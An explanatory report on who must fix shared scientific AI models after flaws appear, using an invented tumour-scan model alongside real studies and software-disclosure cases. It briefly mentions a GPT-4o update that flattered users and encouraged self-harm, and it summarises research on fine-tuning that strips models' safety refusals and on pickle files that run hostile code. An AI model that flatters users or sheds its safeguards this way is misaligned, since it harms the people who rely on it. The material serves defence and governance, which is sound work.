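# Who is responsible for patching a shared scientific model after a safety flaw is found

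## What is a shared scientific model, and who has a hand in it?

A shared scientific model is an AI model for research that several institutions built together, or that one built and many others reuse. Its makers usually publish it for download, and anyone who downloads it has a complete copy that they can run, change and pass on. If a safety flaw turns up later, the copies may have it too, and the people using them may never have had contact with the original makers.

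In an invented case, two universities, a national laboratory, a hospital and a company train a model that finds tumours in medical scans. A public research agency pays for part of the work. The hospital supplies the scans and the labels that mark the tumours, the laboratory supplies computing time, and the universities and the company write the software and run the training. One of the universities posts the model on a public website. Other people make 40 known derivatives of it, and a manufacturer outside the project builds one of these into a commercial scanner. The model later turns out to have two flaws. Flaw A is in the file format, which can run hostile code on a computer that loads the model. Flaw B is in the training data, where someone mislabelled scans from one type of machine, so the model misses tumours on images from that type.

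Everyone involved may agree that both flaws need attention. But the hospital has the scans, the university has the password to the download page, and only the manufacturer knows who bought the scanner.

### What people download and copy

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training. A training program sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to fit the training data, which in the tumour case are the labelled scans. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. Loading code reads the saved file and rebuilds the model in a computer's memory. Users need the weights and the loading code, but not the training data, which they will rarely get to see when the data are patients' scans.

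Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to suit it to a particular task. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable module called an adapter. People also compress models to run on smaller hardware, and merge the weights of several models into one. All of the resulting models are derivatives, as are plain copies, and a derivative that someone continues to develop separately is a fork. The original source of a component is upstream of everyone who builds on it, and they are downstream.

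For research purposes, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it is built from another model's weights, not if it merely shares an architecture or some code. This definition is slightly too narrow for tracing flaws. Flaw B is in the weights, so models that reuse them are likely to have it too. Flaw A is in the file format and the code that accepts it, so a laboratory that uses the project's code for its own model can inherit flaw A without sharing any weights. A modifier who saves the tumour model's weights in a safer format removes flaw A but keeps flaw B.

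Much of the copying goes through model hubs, websites that host models and datasets for download. The largest, Hugging Face, listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). A family of 40 is modest by Hugging Face's standards. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the site. One of their examples is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from two of those 18. IBM could therefore have known about every direct derivative and still had no dealings with nearly nine tenths of the family.

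Information about a model is often lost as others build on it. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses, performance and risks, and the cards tended to get shorter from parent to derivative. A caution on the university's page may therefore be missing from the page of a derivative that strangers have fine-tuned twice. The figure of 40 derivatives is a minimum. Uploaders to Hugging Face can name the parent of their model, but the field is optional, nobody verifies it, and *modelDNA* (2026) describes it as frequently absent. A company that downloads the model for a product need not upload anything.

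### Who controls what, and who can know what

Most maps of the people behind an AI model start from a commercial supply chain. The one in Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* runs from data providers through model providers, hubs and adapters to app developers and users. They drew it after a 2024 workshop that Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held with the code-hosting site GitHub. A map for a jointly built scientific model must add a funder and replace the single "model provider" with several institutions, perhaps only one of which can publish a new version.

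| Role | In the tumour case | Controls | Can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The research agency | Terms of the grant, including any money for upkeep | What the project promised; little about the files |
| Data provider | The hospital | The scans, the labels and access to both | Who labelled the scans, and which machine took each one |
| Co-developer | Universities, laboratory, company | Its own share of the design and training | The weak points of the part it worked on |
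| Maintainer | The university that posted the model | Official releases and their documentation | Problems that people report to it; derivatives that name their parent |
| Hub | The download site | Whether a file stays up, and what warning stands beside it | Uploads, download counts and scan results; little about use elsewhere |
| Modifier | Makers of the 40 derivatives | The weights and file format of its own version | What it changed; seldom how the original came about |
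| Integrator | The scanner manufacturer | Which version the product contains, and its updates | Who bought the product; often nothing about the training data |
| User | Clinics and radiologists | Whether to rely on the model, and on which machines | How patients fared; sometimes not even which model is inside |

The maintainer is whoever controls the releases. A steward is whoever looks after the model once it is released. If the researcher who held the password has left and nobody reads the messages, the university is still the maintainer, but the model has no steward. One organisation can also hold several roles, or the roles can be split among several organisations. Srikumar and colleagues point out that a hub that runs models on its own servers can monitor their use much as an app developer can. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk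 Management*, divide the handling of data alone into four roles: creating or labelling the data, defining a collection, hosting it, and choosing it for training. The hospital in the tumour case does the first three itself, but for a dataset scraped from the web, they may fall to people who have never heard of one another.

Developers know their model's limitations but not how others will use it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that those who deploy the model, and who adapt it to the setting where harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically capable. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. Legal and policy scholars speak of an "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as the limit of what a party can see beyond its own contractual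 partners. When a model is a free public download, its maker can see even less, because it may not know who downloaded it.

Sheh and Geappen compare this with processed food. A batch number lets a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient to its supplier, who can then alert every other manufacturer that received the same batch. Comparable traceability for AI is still being developed. Until it exists, they argue, researchers may be the only people who can understand the risks in the data and models they chose to build on and explain them to others, while end-users are the most exposed and the least informed. Hubs do not make up for the missing traceability. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for suspicious code, but its *Pickle Scanning* says that checking a file remains "your responsibility as a user".

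### Four kinds of flaw

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of a model or dataset that breaks a safety or security policy, written or unwritten. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition and reserves "incident" for an event that has already done harm or broken a policy. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Flaw A is a vulnerability, while Flaw B needs no attacker and can arise when the wrong machine is used for a patient.

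It is useful to sort flaws by cause because the cause largely determines who can do anything about them. Flaw A is in the code or file. A real example is pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out one after another to rebuild the object. Some of these instructions fetch a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. An attacker who edits the file can name a function that passes commands to the operating system, and those commands run when the victim loads the model. Formats such as Safetensors prevent this by allowing only data in a fixed layout.

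Safer formats have not displaced pickle. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories, the folders that hold models, created between July 2025 and June 2026. These included repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Very few of the files look like attacks. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of them and rated 21 unsafe. The problem also affects medical imaging. NIST's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a function in MONAI, an AI toolkit for health-care imaging, that unpickled certain data automatically and without any check. There was no known fixed version when the entry appeared.

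Flaw B is in the training data. A Swiss breast-screening study shows what its effects could look like, though the cause there was probably different. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial detection program on 22,673 past mammograms from three makes of machine. With the same cut-off score for all three, the program flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images, 90.5% on GE images and 65.7% on Philips images. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 48% or as high as 81%, but radiologists had caught 33 of the 35. A separate cut-off for the Philips machine raised the program's rate to 77.1%. An executive of the software company told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That would fit a shortage of Philips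 images rather than bad labels, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the company has published no detailed account of its data.

A model can also respond badly in some circumstances even when its file is safe and its labels are right. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, cite a study in which an AI reader began recalling about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the pictures so slightly that people could hardly see it, and resetting the AI's cut-off brought recalls back to normal. Their audit of 498 British mammography systems found seven models of machine, with two to seven software versions in use for each. They assign responsibilities to AI suppliers, equipment manufacturers, screening units and medical physics services, which is sensible but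 leaves open who must act first when an upgrade goes wrong.

Dangerous capability is a different problem, because the model does what its makers trained it to do. A model trained on biological sequences might be more useful to an attacker than a tumour detector, which offers little. Srikumar and colleagues count such biological models among those that developers now release openly. They also warn that downstream developers can fine-tune away the original developers' safeguards. The harm then depends on who has the weights and what they intend to do with them.

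### Five duties inside one word

Being "responsible" for a flaw can mean having to investigate it, warn others, repair the model, withdraw it, or compensate the people it harmed. These duties require different powers, and arguments about responsibility often get confused because one person means repair and another means payment. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest published scheme. In it, recourse halts a harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention stops it from happening. The paper connects the subject to the older "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a system that blame is easy to shift or lose. However, the scheme starts from the harm, and with a shared model much of the work is finding out what is wrong and telling people.

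Investigating a flaw means establishing what it is and which versions of the model have it. A competent programmer with the file can do this alone for flaw A, but flaw B is harder. Blum and colleagues could count missed cancers only because they could link screening records to a regional cancer registry, and they still could not inspect the training data. In the tumour case, a clinic might notice the misses and the hospital might find the bad labels, but they would need to combine their findings to show that the bad labels explain the misses.

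Warning means telling the people who can act, often through coordinated disclosure, in which a private report comes first and publication follows once they have had time to respond. A warning helps little if it misstates what users should do, as happened with MONAI. In April 2026 a security notice in GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026) described another MONAI function that unpickled files without checking them, and referred readers to release 1.5.2. According to the later notice in Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, the first one had declared the flaw fixed in that release, but nobody had changed the code in question since July 2024, so users who upgraded to 1.5.2 still had the flaw.

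Repair means producing a patch, a change meant to remove or contain the flaw, and getting it to the people who need it. MONAI's patch came with the next version. *What's new in 1.6.0* lists a switch in the affected component from pickle to JSON, a plain-text data format, and a setting that lets users turn pickle back on. The developers could supply the safer default, but each user decided whether to keep it. For flaw B, the university controls the release but could not make the repair alone, because it would need corrected labels from the hospital and probably more computing time from the laboratory.

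A maintainer can withdraw its own upload or deprecate it, which means publishing a notice that nobody should use it any longer. Neither step recalls the copies that others already have. Withdrawal can also be partial. Blum and colleagues raise the possibility of stopping use of the AI on certain machines. For the tumour model, that would contain flaw B quickly, but the clinics and the scanner manufacturer would make the decision rather than the university.

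If anyone is owed compensation, it is the patient whose tumour the scanner missed. Whoever made the mistake may not be the one who has to pay it. The wrong labels came from the hospital's data, the university published the weights, and the manufacturer sold the scanner.

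## What can be fixed after copies of a model have spread?

Nobody can be responsible for making an impossible repair, so responsibility depends partly on which repairs exist and which copies they reach. Flaw A, the file format that can run hostile code, is fairly easy to fix. Flaw B, the mislabelled scans, is harder to fix because the scans have affected the model's weights, and most of the 40 derivatives have their own altered version of them. The table lists the main options, with rough costs.

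| Repair | What it treats | Who can do it | Rough cost | Existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the loading code | Flaw A | Maintainer of the loading software | Hours or days of programming | Protects users who install the update |
| Convert the file format | Flaw A | Anyone with the file | Minutes of computing | Old files stay as they are |
| Retrain on corrected data | Flaw B; dangerous capability, if the new data omit the hazard | Whoever has the data, the code and the computers | Days of computing for a small model, millions of dollars for the largest | Unchanged |
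| Fine-tune the fault away | Flaw B; bad responses | Anyone with the weights and good examples | Hours or days of computing | Changes only the copy in hand |
| Ship a small add-on patch | Mostly bad responses | The base model's maintainer makes it; each user attaches it | Minutes or hours of computing, plus testing | Only where someone attaches it |
| Add an external filter | Bad inputs or outputs of any origin | Whoever runs the model | Programming and some running costs | Only where someone installs it |
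| Withdraw the model | Any flaw, by containment | Maintainer or hub | Almost nothing | Unchanged; stops new downloads from that page |

Correcting the loading code is the most effective fix. If the new code blocks pickle files, one software update protects a user from every old copy on the computer, including forgotten ones. The user still has to install the update and, as with MONAI, leave the old format switched off. Converting the file is quick, but it leaves the original in place. The conversion program may also have to open the suspect file, so it is safer to run it on an isolated machine.

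Fixing Flaw B requires new weights or a way around the old ones. The thorough solution is to retrain from scratch, which is a major project for the largest scientific models. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that training the DNA model Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 H100 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. At $4 per GPU-hour, the price Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues use for their estimates in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), 2,000 GPUs would cost about $5.8 million a month.

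Fine-tuning on correctly labelled scans from the affected machine would be much cheaper. The scanner manufacturer could do it without waiting for the university if it had enough of these scans. But some of the old errors might remain, and improving results on one machine could worsen them on another, so someone would have to retest the model on all the machines.

An external filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the weights, so anyone who has the weights can still run the model without the filter. The manufacturer could have its scanner recognise images from the affected type of machine and send them to a radiologist without an AI score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends filters as protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as safeguards that downstream developers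 can build into products.

The institute notes that withdrawal can at least slow the spread. A maintainer can also reduce use of a bad version sooner by offering a better one, as the maintainers of the LAION image dataset did with a cleaned release.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

An operator can withdraw a flawed version of a model if it keeps the weights on its own servers and users send their requests over the internet. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it could not change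 or remove the copies people had already downloaded.

A host can even repair models that its customers have altered. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, studied services that fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then run it for the customer. They made one small patch for each of two base models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They simulated harmful fine-tuning in stages and trained the patch at each stage to restore refusals without harming performance on ordinary tasks. They then added the same patch to models that simulated customers had fine-tuned on harmful examples, alone or mixed with ordinary ones. The patch raised the share of harmful test requests that these models handled safely from between 1% and 20% to between 94% and 100%. Accuracy on tasks such as summarising and mathematics changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points, and adding the patch took about half a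 second per customer.

This works because the service knows which base model each customer started from and keeps the weights, so customers cannot remove the patch. In the tumour case, the university knows of 40 derivatives but controls none of them.

### Carrying a patch over to a derivative

When the university publishes repaired weights, existing derivatives do not change. A fine-tuned model is usually a complete set of weights in its own file, with no link to the base model. Adapters are a partial exception because they load on top of the base, but an adapter trained on the old weights may work badly with the repaired ones.

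The makers of derivatives could repeat their fine-tuning on the repaired base, if they still have the data and the money. A cheaper option is to carry the patch over as a weight difference. Suppose that one weight is 0.80 in the base model. A modifier's fine-tuning raised it to 0.90 in a derivative, and the university's repair lowered it to 0.70 in the base. The repair is the difference between the patched and the original base, 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. Adding it to the derivative gives:

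0.90 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.80

A real patch does this for millions or billions of weights at once. Ideally, the derivative keeps what its maker taught it and also gains the repair. In the example, however, the two changes cancelled out, so the derivative's weight is now 0.80, the same as in the faulty base. One such weight does not make a fault, but if the changes cancel in many of the weights that matter, the derivative may lose the repair, its specialised skill, or some of both. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the patch works, so someone has to test the result.

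If a modifier has removed layers from the model, the patch cannot be added to the derivative because some numbers in the patch have no counterpart there. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) offers a method for moving fine-tuning to a new version of a model without retraining, and suggests removing or duplicating layers where the two versions differ in depth. It also calls for continued monitoring and validation of models updated this way.

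Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested transferring weight differences between model versions, measuring general ability rather than safety. They subtracted the weights of plain Llama 3.0 from those of the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, and added the difference to plain Llama 3.1. Without further training, this raised the score on school mathematics problems from 56.6 to 79.8, compared with 86.5 for Meta's own instruction-trained Llama 3.1. It raised the instruction-following score from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above Meta's 80.5. The modified model fell further short on harder mathematics, scoring 29.9 against Meta's 50.3.

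The results were much worse when the two versions were far apart. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots from the training of another model, OLMo 2, and treated them as successive releases. The fourth scored 64.5 on the school mathematics problems. Adding a difference computed from the third snapshot raised this to 68.6, but adding one computed from the first cut it to 27.5. They conclude that transfer works best between versions whose weights can be blended into a good model. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the tumour model probably meets that condition, but a copy that several strangers have merged and retrained may not.

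File size is a smaller obstacle. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) describes a compressed set of weight changes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The changes take up about 3 gigabytes, roughly a fifth of the size of the full model.

### How well distributable patches work

A patch can also be a separate part that users attach to the model. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vendors send out such parts between major releases. The patch is a short sequence of trained numbers that the user's software places in front of every input, without changing the model's weights. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the patch added 0.003% to the parameter count and took 1.7 hours to train, using a safer model's answers as examples. It reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for an adapter with about 200 times as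 many parameters.

Combining patches was harder. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the unpatched model had a toxic rate of 100%, which the toxicity patch cut to 43%. When Arif and colleagues averaged this patch with one for gender bias, the rate returned to 100%. The best compromise was to train a single patch on the two problems in turn, mixing in old examples, which still left the toxic rate at 58%. A maintainer who finds a second flaw may therefore have to rebuild the first patch as well.

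In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tried to patch models that other people had made and published, which makes theirs the experiment closest to the problem of a shared model. They built a patch from a small Llama model in one or two minutes on a single GPU and added it to eight public relatives of that model. They measured refusal of harmful requests, refusal to help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. The average safety score rose by 8.5 points, from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, and the average over all four measures rose by 2.3 points, but three of the eight models got worse overall. In a further test on four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter model, safety improved by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless questions fell by 7.6 and the overall average fell slightly.

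These figures are uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using a single judge could change the average result from a safety gain to a loss. The tumour model could be checked more reliably against medical records showing which patients had cancer, but few of the 40 modifiers are likely to have such records.

Han and Takahashi also found that a derivative's internal similarity to the base did not predict how much the patch helped, which is a strong reason to test every derivative separately. One of the three models that had got worse improved slightly overall when they rebuilt the patch with different harmless examples, so a patch-maker may be able to help a particular derivative if its owner reports the problem. Han and Takahashi recommend releasing such patches in stages, after a review for misuse, because someone could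 repurpose them to weaken safeguards.

### How long safeguards last

Some users may want to restore a dangerous capability after a repair removes it, whereas nobody has a reason to restore flaw B. The usual attempt at a repair is unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities. Maiwald and colleagues review earlier experiments in which a few hundred steps of further training could restore the lost ability at negligible cost. Developers of defences against such tampering often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Independent testers have found that the best withstand several hundred, according to a review that Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite in *TamperBench*.

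In a broader test, Hossain and colleagues, a team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, subjected 21 open-weight language models to nine kinds of tampering, from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models, including five versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

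This was a worst-case test, so its results apply more to determined users than to a hospital that adapts a model in good faith. It also focused on models that have the knowledge to answer a harmful request but refuse, rather than models that lack it. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says that today's defences do not "yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model stays safe if someone chooses to modify it.

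Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. Before Han and Takahashi applied their patch, the eight Llama relatives scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the comparison model. Four derivatives of a Qwen model showed no such average loss. A maintainer who repairs a base model therefore cannot assume that future derivatives will keep the repair.

The main alternative is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, says filtering the data was over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. They add that filtering seems to work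 better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as toxic language.

Even a tenfold increase leaves the cost of reversing filtering small. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering of a model with 6.9 billion parameters for less than 100 dollars. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a maintainer that discovers the hazard after release has to train a new model, and the old one remains in circulation.

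### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a shared scientific model whose developers filtered its training data for safety. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed it with NVIDIA and researchers from three Californian universities, and the team published the weights, code and training data. The model learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, but the developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

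The weakness was partly reversible in later tests. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on some of the excluded kinds of virus. After less than one GPU-hour, it could model the sequences of closely related viruses about as well as harmless DNA of a kind included in its original training. For more distant relatives, much longer training brought only a modest improvement in one family of viruses and no significant improvement in another.

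Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. After about 29 GPU-hours of extra training, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That brought Evo 2 much closer to models trained on unfiltered data, but the correlation was still weak. Some of the relevant information was in the model even before the extra training, so leaving out the viruses had not removed everything the developers might have wanted to exclude.

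It is hard to say how much excluding data from Evo 2's training achieved, because nobody knows how well the model would have done with that data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering had little effect on predictions about other proteins. On viral proteins, it reduced performance more in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and in the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations fell by 0.124. Most of that loss came from one family of viruses. Given access to the excluded sequences, restoring the lost performance cost at most about 80 dollars in computing.

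## How does software handle a flaw in a component many products use?

Most software contains components that other people wrote, so a flaw in one popular component can end up in thousands of products whose makers have never dealt with the component's author. Programmers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately before making it public.

### From private report to repaired product

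On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. An attacker could use it to run code on a web server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaw was in how PHP manages memory. If a request reached the memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave partly prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

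A report like this sets off a chain of work by different people, and very little of it is compulsory.

| Step | Who acts | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder | Custom, and the finder's own policy |
| Confirmation | The maintainer reproduces the flaw and judges its severity | The maintainer's disclosure policy, if there is one |
| Embargo | Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet | An agreement, often with no penalty for breaking it |
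| Fix | The maintainer | Usually nothing for a volunteer; contracts and sometimes law for a company |
| Public identifier | A body authorised to issue CVE numbers | The rules of the CVE Program |
| Advisory | The maintainer names the bad versions and the remedy | The disclosure policy again |
| Repackaging | Distributors build the fix into their own versions | Support promises to their customers |
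| Update | Integrators and operators install it | Contracts, sector rules and product law |

OpenAI independently reported the same PHP problem on the same day as Calif. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) makes private reporting the default but sets no fixed date for publication. OpenAI may publish without the maintainer's consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maintainer cannot be reached or does not act. The policy states that it creates no contract, so a maintainer could not enforce it.

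The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies have written a guide for maintainers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It recommends acknowledging a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. The maintainer should then let the finder check the fix and look for similar flaws elsewhere in the product. The guide discourages silent fixes, which remove a flaw without mentioning it, because users are much less likely to install them. It also notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have a disclosure policy, and that expectations vary for open-source maintainers.

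A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. The flaw in PHP's memory handling, for example, is CVE-2026-109618. An advisory then lists the versions that have the flaw and what to install instead. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells developers of PHP packages to merge the fix, release the new version, publish the advisory and only then announce it. Composer, the program that installs these packages, blocks any version that the advisory lists. A wrong list, like the one in the MONAI notice, would let a flawed version through.

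### The PHP embargo breaks

Distributors need a fix early so that their users can install it as soon as the details are public. But CISA's guide warns that each extra participant could leak the flaw. A long embargo also gives attackers more time to find it themselves. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) cites Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, as saying that close to 100 vendors were in the PHP embargo.

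The bugs stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had also published a video of a working attack by mistake, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. The Foundation moved the release up by a day but said it could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

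One of them, Chainguard, published repaired builds anyway at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users had nothing to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that much was already public, and that the bug was easy to find. Adermann replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo would last under Lorenc's standard.

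Outside reports do not settle the dispute. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, but those attempts may have failed. Lorenc's point that the bug was easy to find is stronger. Chainguard found it in one night with an AI model and a basic prompt, although one of the original researchers had already told the company that something was coming in PHP. An embargo protects users less when others can find the flaw from a rumour.

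Operators took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. By the end of October, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reported that the feared mass hacks had largely not happened.

### Why old copies last for years

PHP's developers patched only versions 8.2 and later, because they no longer support anything older. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. The scan did not test whether those systems were vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

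Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, shows how long this can go on. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker only had to make a program record a certain piece of text, for instance by typing it into a login form. Log4j would treat the text as an instruction to look something up on the attacker's server, and could then run the attacker's code.

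The maintainers, volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, released a fix quickly and followed it with others when the first proved incomplete. But many products contained Log4j only because another component used it. If the author of that component had stopped releasing new versions, the old Log4j could stay in the product despite Apache's fixes. Zhong, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem*, name such inactive packages as a reason Log4Shell remained a risk for years.

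In late 2023, nearly two years after the fix, the security firm Veracode found that 2.8% of about 38,000 applications it had scanned still used a version of Log4j with the Log4Shell flaw. Another 32% used an older generation of the software that had stopped receiving fixes in 2015. A US government review board had predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

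### How users find out that they are affected

During Log4Shell, many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) suggests that little had improved by October 2026. Operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions. Ideally, it also lists the components inside those components. When a new advisory appears, a hospital with SBOMs for its equipment can search them for the affected component instead of calling every manufacturer.

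A match does not prove that the flaw affects the product, because the product may never run the flawed code. The manufacturer can report this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which marks a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Suppose the tumour scanner contains MONAI but never calls the function that opens pickle files. Its SBOM would still match the flaw. The manufacturer could then issue a VEX statement of "not affected", but the hospital would have to trust that the manufacturer had checked.

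Version pinning means recording exactly which version of each component a product should use, often with a digital fingerprint of the file. This prevents a malicious or broken release from entering the product unnoticed. But it also keeps a flawed version in place until someone changes the record, so a team that pins its components has to watch for advisories.

Digital signing lets users check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the file is safe, since the Log4j releases that contained the Log4Shell flaw were as authentic as the ones that fixed it.

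### When the maintainer has quit

This process requires a maintainer to read the report and write the fix. If the component no longer has one, the person who found the flaw can report it to a national coordinator such as CISA or publish the finding without a maintainer's response. Users can replace the component, remove it, or fork it and repair the fork. Open-source licences generally allow forking, but a repaired fork helps only the users who hear about it and switch.

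Developers who use a package often do not know that its maintainer has left. Zhong and colleagues examined Python's public package index as it stood in January 2023, when it held 415,151 packages and had no official way to declare a whole package deprecated. They counted 103,733 packages as inactive, meaning that nobody had changed the code for a year and the next release was overdue based on the package's own release history. Only 9,173 packages carried any declaration of deprecation, usually because the developer had archived the code on GitHub, and just 8.7% of the declarations suggested an alternative.

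The researchers also surveyed package developers and users. Of the developers of inactive packages, 75.4% did not intend to announce deprecation, while 89.5% of users wanted to be told. Developers lacked time, were unsure how to make an announcement, and often had little idea who used their package. When there was an announcement, two thirds of users were still unaware of it six months later, mainly because they rarely checked whether their components were still maintained. Most users said they would act if a vulnerability affected them.

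Deprecation notices seem to help. Packages with a notice attracted fewer new dependent packages and fewer unanswered problem reports than inactive packages without one. This was a statistical comparison, not an experiment, so some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who bothers to post a notice. Still, a departing maintainer can write a notice in minutes, which is far less work than a repair.

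### Flaws arrive faster than fixes

Maintainers who have stayed now face a different problem, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of that ledger, which counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

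As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had by its own count reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched flaws were about 12% of those reported, compared with about 4% in VulnCheck's count. In both counts, most of the reported flaws had no known fix.

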